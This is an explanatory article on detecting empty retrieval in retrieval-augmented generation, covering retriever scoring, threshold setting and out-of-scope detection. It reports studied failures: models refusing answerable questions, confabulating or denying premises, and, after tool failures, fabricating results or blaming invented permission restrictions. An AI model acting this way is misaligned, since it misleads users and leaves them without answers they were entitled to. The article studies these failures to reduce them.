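# Empty retrieval in retrieval-augmented generation: detecting that the answer is not in the sources

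## What empty retrieval is and how it differs from a wrong answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions using a collection of documents. A search component, the retriever, returns the passages it ranks highest for the question. A language model, the generator, then writes an answer from the question and those passages. Organisations use RAG so that a model can use material that was not in its training data, such as internal manuals or recent web pages, and so that readers can check an answer against its source.

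Empty retrieval is a retrieval that returns no passages, or only passages that lack the information needed to answer. An ordinary search almost always returns something, so the term mostly covers passages that seem relevant but lack that information. Empty retrieval is a problem with the generator's input, while a wrong answer is a problem with its output, and either can happen without the other. A model can answer correctly from its training when the passages are useless, and it can misread a passage that contains the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) documented both cases in *Sufficient Context*.

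### How a question becomes an answer

Most retrieval-augmented generation systems follow the same steps, which Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, drawing on three systems they built. For example, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, a test of whether models admit that they lack an answer, built a system over the wiki of the video game *Minecraft*. They took 2,642 pages as they stood on 31 March 2025 and cut them into 11,612 passages of at most 1,500 characters. Neighbouring passages overlap by up to 250 characters, which lowers the risk that a cut separates a fact from its subject. Passages that are too small make some questions unanswerable, while overly long ones include irrelevant text with the answer.

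The search itself runs in two ways at once. Keyword scoring, in a standard form called BM25, rewards a passage for the words it shares with the question. Each shared word contributes

IDF × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + b·L/L̄)),

where IDF is a weight that grows with the rarity of the word, f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and L/L̄ is the length of the passage relative to the average. With the constants of the *Minecraft* system (k₁ = 1.5, b = 0.75), one occurrence in a passage of average length multiplies the rarity weight by 1 and two occurrences by 1.43. No amount of repetition takes the factor past 2.5.

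The other way uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The retriever compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector p by cosine similarity, (q · p) / (‖q‖‖p‖), which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The intuition, as Barnett and colleagues put it, is that text close in meaning to the question is likely to contain the answer, but cosine similarity measures only the closeness.

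Each method returns its 20 best passages, and the system merges the two lists by rank. A passage at rank r in a list scores 1/(60 + r), and the system keeps the five passages with the highest totals, which makes this top-k retrieval with k = 5. A passage ranked first in both lists scores 2/61 whether or not it contains the answer, because the score depends only on its rank relative to the other 11,611 passages. Many systems add a reranker at this point, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. Thakur and colleagues tested one as a variant.

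Finally, the system puts the question and the five passages into a prompt. The prompt lets the model use the passages, but if neither the passages nor the model's own knowledge contains the answer, it instructs the model to refuse and name the missing information.

### One question and three responses

In one test question, a player asks how many armor points copper horse armor would provide. The answer is 4, but the wiki's page on the item dates from 29 July 2025, four months after the collection was frozen, so no search of that collection can find it. The search still returns plausible pages on horse armor, which list the armor points for leather, iron, gold and diamond but not for copper.

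Thakur and colleagues print three responses to a question about copper horse armor. Gemma 4 31B responded that the context listed only the other four materials and did not contain the answer, and that answering would require knowing whether copper horse armor exists. This is abstention, a response that reports the information as missing instead of answering. Qwen3 32B, with step-by-step reasoning on, responded that the armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give 0 points, then offered the value for golden armor. This is premise denial, a response that claims without grounds that the thing asked about does not exist. Llama 3.3 70B, run without retrieval, responded that the armor gives 8 points. This is confabulation, an answer that neither the passages nor the model's knowledge supports. When given the passages, the same model abstained.

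Premise denial sounds careful, and the claim may even have been true when the researchers froze the collection. But a question can come from a later date than both the collection and the model's training, so the absence of something from either is poor evidence about the present. A player who has just seen copper horse armor in the game will ignore a denial that it exists, but a program that uses the answer as input for its next step has no such knowledge to correct it. Models can also mistake missing information for evidence of absence when the question involves nothing unfamiliar. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) asked a system how much a company had raised in December 2018. The passages covered the company's 2018 but didn't mention fundraising, and the model answered that the company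 had raised no funds.

Abstaining can also be a mistake. In a false refusal, the system withholds an answer that the sources support. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked which mob (a video game creature) would make a cave spider run away. It replied that the context did not contain the answer, even though the top passage stated that cave spiders are scared of armadillos.

### Causes that look alike from outside

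A user who gets "I could not find that" or a confidently invented answer cannot tell what went wrong earlier in the pipeline. Several faults can produce either result, and they need different fixes.

The copper horse armor question exposes an index gap, meaning that no passage in the searched collection contains the answer. Barnett and colleagues list this first among their failure points, as "missing content", and *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) calls it an index hole. Better search cannot help. Someone has to add documents (a fresh copy of the wiki after July 2025 would have been enough) or send the question to another source. Until then, the system should abstain unless it is allowed to answer from memory.

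In a search miss, the collection contains the answer but the returned passages do not. For questions that the *Minecraft* collection could answer, the five returned passages omitted the passage the question was based on 9% of the time. The answer can be lost at any step. In one example from Leung and colleagues, the way the documents were split caused the miss. Asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, their system failed to retrieve a passage about the Pacific because it referred to "the country" without naming it. In another example, the retriever found the passage containing a defendant's sentence, but the reranker ranked it too low to reach the generator. Developers can address search misses by rewriting the query, combining keyword and embedding search, splitting documents along their own structure, or training the reranker on text from the field in question.

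The terminology is inconsistent enough to cause mistakes. The review *Engineering the RAG Stack* (2026) uses "missing content" for information that is in the knowledge base but that the search fails to find, which is nearly the opposite of what Barnett and colleagues mean by the term.

The answer may be missing from the collection, or the retriever may have failed to find it. Applying the remedy for one problem to the other repairs the wrong component. The generator can't tell which problem occurred because it sees only five passages, not the whole collection. At most, it can truthfully report that those passages lack the answer.

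Sometimes the passages cover only part of the question. Leung and colleagues asked about the financing of two companies, Vanguard Media Group in 2019 and Energex Corp. in 2021, and every top-ranked passage concerned only one of them. The natural fix is to split the question and search for each half separately. If the search still finds no answer to one half, the system can answer the other and say what is missing.

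An empty list is rarer, because top-k retrieval returns the k highest-ranked passages however poorly they match. It occurs when a filter, such as a date restriction or a minimum score, removes every candidate. The collection may still contain the answer, so the sensible next step is to loosen the filter or rephrase the query, and to abstain if that fails.

A failed tool call differs from empty retrieval because the search never ran properly. The database may have been locked, or the server may have refused permission, so the failure is not evidence about what the documents contain. The remedy is to retry, and to report the error if it persists. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) lists what models do instead, including reading missing data as zero or "none" and blaming a policy or permission restriction that the tool never declared. In the tests of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*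 (2026), between 6 and 26% of runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication. The share rose as high as 38% for faults that returned partial data, while outright denials tended to produce honest reports of failure. An ordinary search miss resembles partial data much more closely than a denial. A broken interface can attach an error flag to its output, but as Chandradevan and colleagues point out, a search tool cannot detect that it failed, so the system has to predict the failure from the search results.

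### When passages are sufficient

Identifying empty retrieval requires a test for whether a set of passages contains "the information needed to answer". Joren and colleagues proposed a definition that much of the later work uses or disputes.

 

Passages provide sufficient context for a question exactly when at least one answer is plausible given the information in them. A plausible answer must also be the right kind of thing, such as a location for a question about a birthplace.

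The older notion of entailment concerns whether the passages establish that a given answer A is the answer to the question. Sufficiency requires only that the passages establish some answer, so it can be checked without supplying A. This matters in practice because a running system has no answer key. Joren and colleagues could therefore build a classifier that takes only the question and the passages as input.

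The definition allows the source to be wrong, because checking whether a page is true would require the outside knowledge that the definition avoids. If a page in the collection had stated that copper horse armor gives 5 points, the context would have been sufficient and the resulting answer false. Leaving truth out of the definition also protects measurements against errors in a benchmark's own answers. However, it means that a test for empty retrieval does not protect against a document with false information.

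How often retrieval counts as empty depends on how strictly one reads "plausible". Seven points, the value for gold, is a plausible number for copper in the everyday sense, and if that were enough, hardly any retrieval would count as empty. Joren and colleagues rule out this reading elsewhere, where they require the information for a definitive answer and count incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages as insufficient. For example, a passage stating that Bob's mother was born in New York does not establish where Bob was born, but it would if it also stated that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Similarly, "Ali lives in Paris" leaves open whether Ali lives in France or Texas, unless another sentence says that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

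### Answers from memory

Sufficiency concerns only the passages. The generator also has parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its trained weights without a source. There are four possible situations, depending on whether the passages are sufficient and whether the generator's parametric knowledge includes the answer.

| | The model knows the answer anyway | The model does not know it |
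|---|---|---|
| The passages support an answer | Answer from the passages; if memory disagrees, one of the two is wrong or out of date | Answer from the passages, the case for which people build these systems |
| The passages do not support an answer | Answer from memory or abstain, depending on the standard | Abstain; any specific answer is a guess or a confabulation |

Copper horse armor belongs in the bottom right cell for any model whose training data ends before the item appeared. For older facts, the column depends on the model. Chandradevan and colleagues kept their search tool from returning any passage that contained the answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, still answered 3 to 4% of the questions correctly, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered about 41% correctly.

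A correct answer when the passages are insufficient does not prove that the model already knew it. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly in 35 to 62% of such cases, and that memory was only one of the reasons. A guess on a yes/no question has an even chance of being right. In other cases, the passages contained some of the necessary information and the model supplied the rest. For example, one set listed the actresses in a film, and the model had to recall which role one of them had played in a television series.

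Researchers disagree about what counts as success in the bottom left cell. Thakur and colleagues let a model use everything it has, and count abstention as correct only when neither the passages nor the model's knowledge can supply the answer. By this standard, a correct answer from memory is a success, and withholding it is a loss to the user. The grounding standard requires the answer to rest on the supplied passages. Leung and colleagues therefore list "parametric overreliance" as an error type, and note that the knowledge involved may be factual. Their example illustrates the dispute poorly because the model worked out a company's liabilities by an invented calculation, which fails by either standard. The better argument for grounding is that a correct answer from memory looks the same as an incorrect one, and the reader has no passage to check it against.

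The choice of standard changes the results considerably. Thakur and colleagues gave nine configurations of six open models a single retrieved passage per question. When told to answer only from the passage, the models declined 93 to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33 to 78% of the answerable ones. With a prompt that allowed them to use their own knowledge, they declined only 5 to 19% of the answerable ones. The single passage was the one behind the question in only 46% of the answerable cases, so a model that obeyed the first prompt had to decline many of the rest, whatever it knew. Those refusals are correct under the grounding standard, though many of them count as false refusals under the other.

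## Why a search returns matches when nothing relevant exists

The search for copper horse armor returned pages about other horse armor because a top-k search cannot return nothing. In *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, Lopez Fune (2026) writes the search as an arg max, which picks the highest-scoring members of a set. Any finite list of scores has a largest member, so a collection of at least k passages always yields k results. The search uses scores only to rank passages, so if every score fell by half, it would return the same k passages in the same order.

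Chandradevan and colleagues created this situation deliberately. For each test question, they removed every passage of the Wikipedia articles behind the answer, about 30 passages in an index of 21 million, and the search tool returned the next-best passages instead. For 8 to 24% of the queries, the results did not change because none of the removed passages had ranked high enough to appear. The results for those queries therefore could not be used to tell whether the answer was in the index.

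A developer can make a search return nothing when its best score is below some threshold t. But a fixed t works only if a given score indicates roughly the same relevance for every question and every collection, and for several reasons it doesn't.

### The best score rises with the size of the collection

Suppose an embedding model assigned every text a random direction in d dimensions. The cosine between two texts would average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 768, a common size, that is 0.036, so a cosine above 0.108 (three standard deviations) is rare for a single pair. For this reason, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses three standard deviations as its threshold for significance. But a search compares the query with every passage. Roughly one random passage in 750 exceeds 0.108, or about 13 in a collection of ten thousand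 and 13,000 in one of ten million.

The largest cosine follows from the same reasoning. The chance that one random cosine exceeds t shrinks roughly as exp(−dt²/2), so among N passages the expected number above t is about N · exp(−dt²/2). That number falls to 1 when

t ≈ √(2 ln N / d).

With d = 768, this gives about 0.155 for ten thousand passages and 0.205 for ten million. Zhang (2013), in *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection*, proved a more exact version, √(1 − N^(−2/(d−1))), which gives 0.154 and 0.203. Zhang's formula is an upper limit for any arrangement of the passages, provided the question's direction is random. The typical maximum at these sizes is a little lower than either formula gives, but it grows in the same way. Going from ten thousand passages to ten million raises the best score by about a third, although no passage in the larger collection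 is more relevant.

Real embeddings are not random, so these figures show the direction of the effect but not its size. In practice, a threshold chosen on a small test collection can become too lenient as the collection grows. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) describes a larger database as an advantage because the nearest neighbor stands out more from the average point, though the gain is very slow in high dimensions. This does not help detect a miss, because the best of ten million irrelevant passages also stands out more than the best of ten thousand.

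Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, calculated how collection size affects a search when only one passage is relevant. If each of the other N − 1 passages has an independent chance p of scoring higher than the relevant one, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^(N−1). With p at one in a million, that probability is 1% for ten thousand passages and over 99.99% for ten million. When the index contains no relevant passage, an irrelevant one always ranks first.

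They then tested trained embedding models on 6,980 real search-engine questions. The index held the relevant passages plus random strings of letters and spaces. A 768-dimensional model ranked at least one random string above the relevant passage for 2.1% of the questions when the index held 100,000 strings, and for 7.0% when it held 100 million. BM25 never did, because a random string is unlikely to contain words from the question.

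Random placement of vectors cannot explain those errors. If the relevant passage has a cosine of 0.5 with the query, the chance that a random vector in 768 dimensions has a higher one is less than one in 10⁴⁸. Reimers and Gurevych concluded that the models use only a small fraction of the available space, so even meaningless strings end up near real questions.

### Training fixes the order and leaves the level open

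Embedding models for search usually get their vectors from contrastive training. Each training question comes with one relevant passage and many irrelevant ones, often the relevant passages of the other questions in the same batch. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, falls when the relevant passage outscores the rest. In the version that Reimers and Gurevych used, it is

L = −log( exp(20·s₊) / Σᵢ exp(20·sᵢ) ),

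where s₊ is the cosine of the relevant passage and the sum runs over all the passages in the batch. Adding a constant c to every score for one question multiplies the numerator and the sum by the same factor, exp(20c), which cancels. *Optimizing What Matters* (2025) proves this as a lemma for contrastive losses of this form.

For example, take a batch of two questions, each with its own relevant passage, and these invented cosines:

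| | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Question B | 0.3 | 0.4 |

For each question, the relevant passage scores 0.1 higher than the irrelevant one, so both rankings are correct and both questions have the same loss, about 0.13. But the irrelevant passage for question A scores twice as high as the relevant passage for question B. A threshold of 0.5 would keep that irrelevant passage and discard the relevant one.

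The second part of the lemma concerns how often a relevant passage for one question scores below an irrelevant passage for another. Adding a suitable constant to each question's scores can raise that rate to almost half, which is chance level, without changing the loss. Once the constants are much larger than the original scores, the comparison depends only on which question received the larger constant.

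The lemma does not apply in full to real retrievers. Cosines cannot exceed 1, so very large constants are impossible, and any shift must come from an actual arrangement of vectors, which the loss also influences. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) cites a proof by Wang and Isola that contrastive training favors, in the limit, embeddings spread evenly over the sphere of possible directions. If training reached that limit, unrelated texts would have cosines near 0, and scores would have an absolute level.

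Some models are trained with a symmetric loss, which has a second term that compares each passage's score for its own question with its scores for the other questions, down the columns of the table. Passage B scores 0.8 with the wrong question and only 0.4 with its own, which adds a loss of about 8, so training would bring the two questions closer to a common scale. The invariance argument is therefore much weaker for these models, but adding the same constant to every score in the table still changes neither term.

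In both versions, every training question comes with a relevant passage. The formula doesn't cover questions that nothing in the batch answers, so it doesn't directly set how low the best score should be when the answer is missing.

### Why unrelated texts can score high

Many trained models produce embeddings that crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading out evenly. Ethayarajh found this property, known as anisotropy, in the language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. Tacheny compared six newer embedding models on the same 1,379 sentence pairs. Human raters gave 24.5% of the pairs a similarity of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. One model gave 17.5% of the pairs a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and another gave 84.5% of them a score that high. All six models ranked the pairs about equally well, even though the levels of their scores differed widely.

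To see how crowding changes the scores, suppose that all the vectors share a component that adds 0.7 to every cosine and are otherwise random. The cosines of unrelated texts then center on 0.7, and the random part varies only 0.3 times as much as it would without the shared component. The best of ten thousand irrelevant passages scores about 0.75, and the best of ten million about 0.76. Collection size makes little difference, but a developer who reads a cosine as a percentage would mistake either passage for a good match.

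Contrastive training can work with such a narrow band because the loss magnifies small differences. The factor of 20 in the formula above is the inverse of a setting called the temperature. E5 was trained with a temperature of 0.01, so its factor was 100. At that factor, a relevant passage whose cosine is 0.05 higher than an irrelevant passage's gets about 150 times the weight. A model trained this way can rank well while using a small part of the scale. In Tacheny's test, 82.6% of E5's cosines were at least 0.8.

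*When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1999) proved that if the spread of distances from a query shrinks relative to their average as dimensions increase, the farthest point eventually lies at almost the same distance as the nearest. In the paper's simulation with a million random points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions. For ten thousand random directions in 768 dimensions, the estimate given earlier implies a ratio of farthest to nearest distance of about 1.17.

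Text embeddings need not behave like random points. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) argues that real data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Beyer and colleagues simulated such a case, and points on a plane inside a high-dimensional space kept nearly all the contrast of two-dimensional data. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) adds that neighbors can still reflect the truth when noise dominates the distances. So the concentration of distances does not show that the ranking is wrong, though it is a better reason not to read much into the size of the gap between the first result and the rest.

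The exception for clustered data matters more for empty retrieval. According to Beyer and colleagues, if the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one, that cluster stands out clearly. If the query falls outside every cluster, picking the nearest cluster can be as meaningless as picking the nearest point. A question about tax law put to the *Minecraft* wiki would fall outside every cluster. The copper horse armor question would fall among the horse armor pages, which are closer to it than the rest of the wiki but still lack the answer.

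High-dimensional data also tend to have hubs, points that appear among the nearest neighbors of unusually many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2009), in *Nearest Neighbors in High-Dimensional Data*, generated 10,000 random points and counted how often each one appeared among the five nearest neighbors of the others. The average count is always five, because each point has five nearest neighbors. In three dimensions the counts stayed fairly close to five, but in 100 dimensions some points appeared in more than a hundred neighbor lists. These points were near the mean of the data. A point near the mean is slightly closer to all the others, and in high dimensions that is enough to put it in many lists. In real data sets, including text compared by cosine, the hubs were mostly near the centers of clusters.

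In a document collection, a hub might be a general overview page that resembles many questions but answers few of them. Such a page would be a likely result when nothing better exists. This extrapolates from the work of Radovanović and colleagues, who compared points with each other, not questions with passages. They also mention an exception for data centered on zero and compared by cosine, where the mean has no direction for points to be close to. Crowded embeddings are not centered on zero unless the system first subtracts their average.

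### Similar tables that lack the answer

Even an embedding model without any of these defects would measure similarity of meaning, and a passage can be similar to a question without answering it. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* with groups of nearly identical tables, only one of which could answer a given question. Their example question is which supplier had deliveries overdue by more than two weeks in the third quarter of 2023. The correct table scores 0.88, but a table covering other periods scores 0.89 because its entry of 14 days is close in meaning to "two weeks".

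Across 209 questions, the best embedding model tested ranked a table from the right group first 67.0% of the time, but ranked the table with the answer first only 18.2% of the time. Within the right group, it did about as well as random choice. In the example, deleting the correct table would leave the top score unchanged at 0.89, so a high score is poor evidence that the answer is present.

### Keyword scores and merged ranks

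BM25 scores are not subject to crowding, and a passage that shares no word with the question scores 0. Scores of 0 for every passage could signal that nothing was found, but a question in ordinary language nearly always shares a word with some passage in a large collection.

Positive BM25 scores have no fixed scale. The score is a sum over the words of the question, so longer questions and rarer words allow higher totals. A common formula for a word's rarity weight is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), where N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 11,612 passages, the size of the *Minecraft* one, a word found in 10 passages has a weight of 7.0 and a word found in 1,000 passages has a weight of 2.45. If the rarer word is the only keyword in a short question, a passage of average length that contains it once scores 7.0. For a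 longer question, a passage of the same length that contains four of the more common words once each scores 9.8, even if it lacks the rare word that the question is about.

The weights also change with the collection. If the wiki grew a thousandfold and still only 10 passages contained the rare word, its weight would rise from 7.0 to 13.9, doubling the score of an unchanged passage that matched only that word. The shape of the whole score list may hold more information than the top score, and Chandradevan and colleagues' predictor uses 14 statistics of that list.

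Merging the two searches by rank discards even this information. Reciprocal rank fusion gives each passage a total by adding 1/(60 + r) for each list it appears in, where r is its rank in that list. Some passage always ranks first in the keyword list, so the highest total for every question is between 1/61 (0.016) and 2/61 (0.033). Within that range, the total reflects how far the two searches agree. A passage that both rank twentieth gets 2/80, or 0.025, and beats a passage that one search ranks first and the other leaves out.

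A high rank in both keyword and semantic search may be some evidence that a page is relevant, but both searches can rank a page highly for matching the topic even when it doesn't contain the answer. For example, a page on horse armor shares words with a question about copper horse armor and is close to it in meaning, so it can come first in both lists.

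## Setting a similarity threshold: what retrieval scores reveal

Raw scores have no absolute scale, so a developer can't copy a threshold from another system or pick a number that sounds strict, such as 0.8. The developer has to measure scores on their own questions and collection. A few hundred labeled questions are enough to set an initial threshold and estimate how many empty retrievals it would catch.

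### Choosing the cut from real questions

The sample should consist of questions that users have asked, because people who write test questions while looking at the documents tend to borrow the documents' wording, which raises the scores. Someone then labels each question answerable or unanswerable. Nearly any threshold would appear to work if the unanswerable questions for the *Minecraft* wiki were all about tax law. The copper horse armor question is a harder and more realistic test.

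A label can describe either the collection or the returned passages. Labeling the collection is useful for deciding which documents to add. The returned passages matter more for deciding whether to answer, because the generator lacks the evidence whether the search missed it or the collection never contained it. In *Predicting Weak Retrieval Without an LLM*, an article from the database company Qdrant, Couzon (2026) labels returned passages strictly, counting a retrieval as weak if the top few results are missing even one piece of evidence that the question needs.

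Next, the developer runs every question through the retriever, records the top score, and plots separate histograms for the answerable and unanswerable questions. The two usually overlap, so any threshold refuses some answerable questions and lets some unanswerable ones through. The developer decides how many false refusals users will tolerate, say 5% of the answerable questions, and sets the threshold so that 5% of the answerable scores fall below it. The share of unanswerable scores below the threshold is the detection recall.

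By default, Couzon sets the threshold where recall minus the false-alarm rate is largest, or fixes recall at a level such as 90%. This suits a system that responds to a low score with a slower, more thorough search, since a false alarm then only adds some computation. If the system refuses instead, a false alarm leaves the user without an answer, so it is safer to start by setting a limit on false refusals.

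A threshold tends to perform better on the questions used to set it than on new ones, so the developer should hold some questions back and measure both rates on those. If the embedding model changes or the collection grows substantially, the measured rates no longer apply, and the developer has to set and test the threshold again.

### Turning the budget into a guarantee

A method called conformal prediction turns the budget into a guarantee without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. The top scores of n answerable questions, sorted from lowest to highest, are s₍₁₎ ≤ s₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ s₍ₙ₎. If a new answerable question comes from the same stream of questions, its top score s is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking.

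The new score lies below s₍ₖ₎ exactly when it lands in one of the k lowest places, which happens with probability k/(n + 1), or slightly less if some scores tie. A system that refuses every question with a score below s₍ₖ₎ therefore refuses an answerable question with at most that probability. To stay within a budget α, the developer takes the largest whole number k for which k/(n + 1) ≤ α:

k = floor(α(n + 1)).

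With 500 answerable questions and a 5% limit on false refusals, α(n + 1) is 25.05, so k = 25 and the system refuses to answer when a question scores below the 25th-lowest score. The probability of a false refusal is then 25/501, or 4.99%. With fewer than 19 answerable questions, k is 0 and no threshold chosen this way can guarantee the 5% limit.

The probability is an average over all the samples of 500 questions the developer might have drawn. The threshold from any one sample typically gives a true false-refusal rate about one percentage point away from 5%, and for nearly half of the samples the rate exceeds 5%. A developer who wants more certainty can set the threshold at the 19th-lowest score instead, which lowers the chance of exceeding 5% to about 9%.

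The guarantee also fails when new questions no longer resemble the old ones. After a game update, for example, players may ask about answerable topics in words that the wiki doesn't use, and the system would refuse more than 5% of those questions.

### What the budget leaves open

The derivation does not involve unanswerable questions, so the guarantee does not cover detection recall. If unanswerable questions had the same score distribution as answerable ones, a threshold set with a 5% budget would catch 5% of them.

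Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, 200 of them unanswerable, and the threshold has a 5% false-refusal rate and 40% recall. The system refuses 40 of the 800 answerable questions and 80 of the 200 unanswerable ones, so two thirds of its 120 refusals are correct. Of the 880 questions that reach the generator, 120 (13.6%) are unanswerable, compared with 20% without a threshold.

The same threshold does worse when unanswerable questions are rare. If only 50 of the 1,000 questions were unanswerable, the system would catch 20 of them and wrongly refuse about 48 answerable questions, so most refusals would be mistakes.

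Researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. Chance is 0.5, and perfect separation is 1. An AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to only modest recall when few false alarms are allowed. The following conversion assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width.

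| AUROC | Recall at a 5% false-refusal budget | Caught out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 7% | 14 |
| 0.65 | 14% | 27 |
| 0.75 | 24% | 49 |
| 0.85 | 43% | 86 |
| 0.95 | 75% | 150 |

On this conversion, the 40% recall in the example requires an AUROC of about 0.84, which many of the predictors below do not reach.

### Keeping a threshold when the encoder changes

Translating each embedding model's cosines onto a common scale can avoid setting a threshold from scratch for every new model. For each of the six models, Tacheny used 5,749 rated sentence pairs to fit an increasing function from cosine to human similarity rating. The functions ranged from an S-shaped curve with two parameters to a free step function, and the choice of function made little difference.

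Before the translation, pairs with a cosine similarity near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 with one model and 0.19 with another. Of the pairs selected by a threshold of 0.8, between 29% and 73% also had a human rating of at least 0.8, depending on the model. After the translation, that share was between 79% and 86% for every model.

The common scale depends on the people who supplied the ratings. When Tacheny applied the functions to two datasets with other rating instructions, the translated scores were too low for all six models, although the models still agreed with one another. The S-shaped curve also levels off below 1. None of its translated scores on the test pairs reached 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would have rejected every pair.

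Translating the scores solves only part of the problem of detecting empty retrieval. Because the translation is an increasing function, it preserves the order of scores, so the AUROC of the top score and the recall at a given budget stay the same. The conformal cut also depends only on that order, so a system using it would refuse the same questions with or without translation. Tacheny also compared pairs of sentences, while a search takes the best score over a whole collection. That best score rises as the collection grows, and the translation would not correct for this.

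### Testing whether a question fits the collection

The conformal rule resembles an older statistical tool, the goodness-of-fit test, which measures how unusual an observation would be if it came from a known distribution. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Know What You Are Talking About?*, used such tests to find questions outside the scope of a collection. Their reference distribution is the set of scores from questions the collection can answer. When the statistic is the top similarity, a new question's p-value is roughly the share of reference questions with lower scores. A question with a p-value of 5% or less counts as out of scope.

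Their formula leaves the new question out of that share, so the p-value can be 0. With 500 reference questions, the rule refuses when the new question ranks in the lowest 26 of 501 places instead of the lowest 25, which gives a false-refusal rate of 5.2%. The difference is larger for small reference sets, and with 39 questions the rate would be 7.5%.

Li and colleagues built one collection from 18 medical textbooks and another from abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. For each collection, they mixed 300 questions from a dataset based on that collection with 300 from an unrelated dataset, and repeated the draw ten times. When the unrelated questions were everyday ones, the top similarity score separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99 for both collections. For one set of general questions put to the PubMed collection, a 5% budget gave a recall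 of 99.6%.

Medical questions from other sources were harder. The AUROC of the top score was 0.85 to 0.97 for the textbooks, but only 0.66 to 0.83 for PubMed. More elaborate statistics, including the average over the 32 nearest passages, did slightly better than the top score on the textbooks but worse on the medical questions for PubMed.

These results are good evidence that scores can flag a question from another field, such as the tax question put to the *Minecraft* wiki, but weaker evidence that they can flag an unanswerable question on the wiki's own subject, such as the one about copper horse armor. Li and colleagues labeled questions as out of scope because of the dataset they came from, without checking whether the collection contained the answers. Some medical exam questions from another dataset may well have answers in the textbooks. Differences in length and style between datasets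 can also separate the two groups of questions.

The experiment also compared six embedding models. MedCPT, a model trained on biomedical searches, led to the most accurate answers on the medical exam questions but had the lowest AUROC for detecting out-of-scope questions. A developer who chooses a model for its search quality should therefore separately measure how well it detects out-of-scope questions.

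To set a cutoff for a new collection without real questions, Li and colleagues had a language model write questions from the passages. For general questions, cutoffs based on these synthetic questions worked about as well as cutoffs based on real ones, but they carry no guarantee because the synthetic questions may not resemble what users ask.

Their second test helps decide when a threshold is out of date. It compares a batch of recent questions with a batch of known answerable ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical distance between the two cumulative distributions of scores. With 50 questions in each batch, a distance above 0.27 is significant at the 5% level. In 500 trials with the textbooks, the test always flagged the recent batch once 30% of its questions were common-sense questions. For medical questions from another exam, that share had to reach at least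 60%.

### The right topic without the answer

Tian and colleagues studied table retrieval in the harder case, where the collection is full of near matches. Their results imply a limit on how well any top-score threshold could detect a missing answer there. The best embedding model ranked the right table first for only 18.2% of the questions, so deleting the right table would leave the top score unchanged for the other 81.8%.

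Suppose a system with a given threshold refuses 5% of the questions when all the right tables are present. After those tables are removed, it still refuses the same questions, and new refusals can come only from the 18.2% whose top score fell. Its recall is therefore at most 23.2%, which it would reach only if every one of those scores fell below the threshold.

Tian and colleagues built most of their near matches by editing tables, which might make the problem artificially hard, so they also collected 77 questions about 217 naturally occurring tables from an industrial partner. The pattern was the same, with one embedding model ranking a table from the right group first for 94.8% of these questions and the table with the answer first for 14.3%. This collection is small, and nobody else can check it because it is private.

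A further experiment suggests that the embeddings miss much of the information about which values belong in the same row. The researchers wrote a row number into every cell and then shuffled the values within each column, so that the tables contained the same words but the rows combined the wrong values. One model still ranked the right table first 31% of the time, down from 37%. Its ranking evidently depended little on which supplier went with which delivery date, although that is what such a question is about.

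A language model answered much less accurately with the five highest-ranked tables than with only the right table. Its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.755 with the right table and at most 0.330 with the top five. With no table, it was 0.014.

A reranker, which reads the question and the table together, helped much more than a larger embedding model. With the same size and starting weights as the largest embedding model, the reranker raised how often the right table ranked first from 18.2% to 57.4%. Training a small embedding model on the edited tables brought this rate to 49.3%, but the same model reached only 6.5% on the natural tables, apparently because it had learned to recognize the kinds of edits in the benchmark.

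### Reading the shape of the score list

The other scores in the list may add information that the top score lacks. Query performance prediction uses such evidence to predict whether a search has succeeded. Its methods include the 14-statistic predictor by Chandradevan and colleagues and several much simpler measures.

In one invented list of five cosine similarities (0.85, 0.62, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58), the top passage scores well above the rest. In another (0.85, 0.84, 0.84, 0.83 and 0.82), all five passages match about equally well.

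| Measure | Formula | One passage stands out | Flat list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | s₁ | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gap | s₁ − s₅ | 0.27 | 0.03 |
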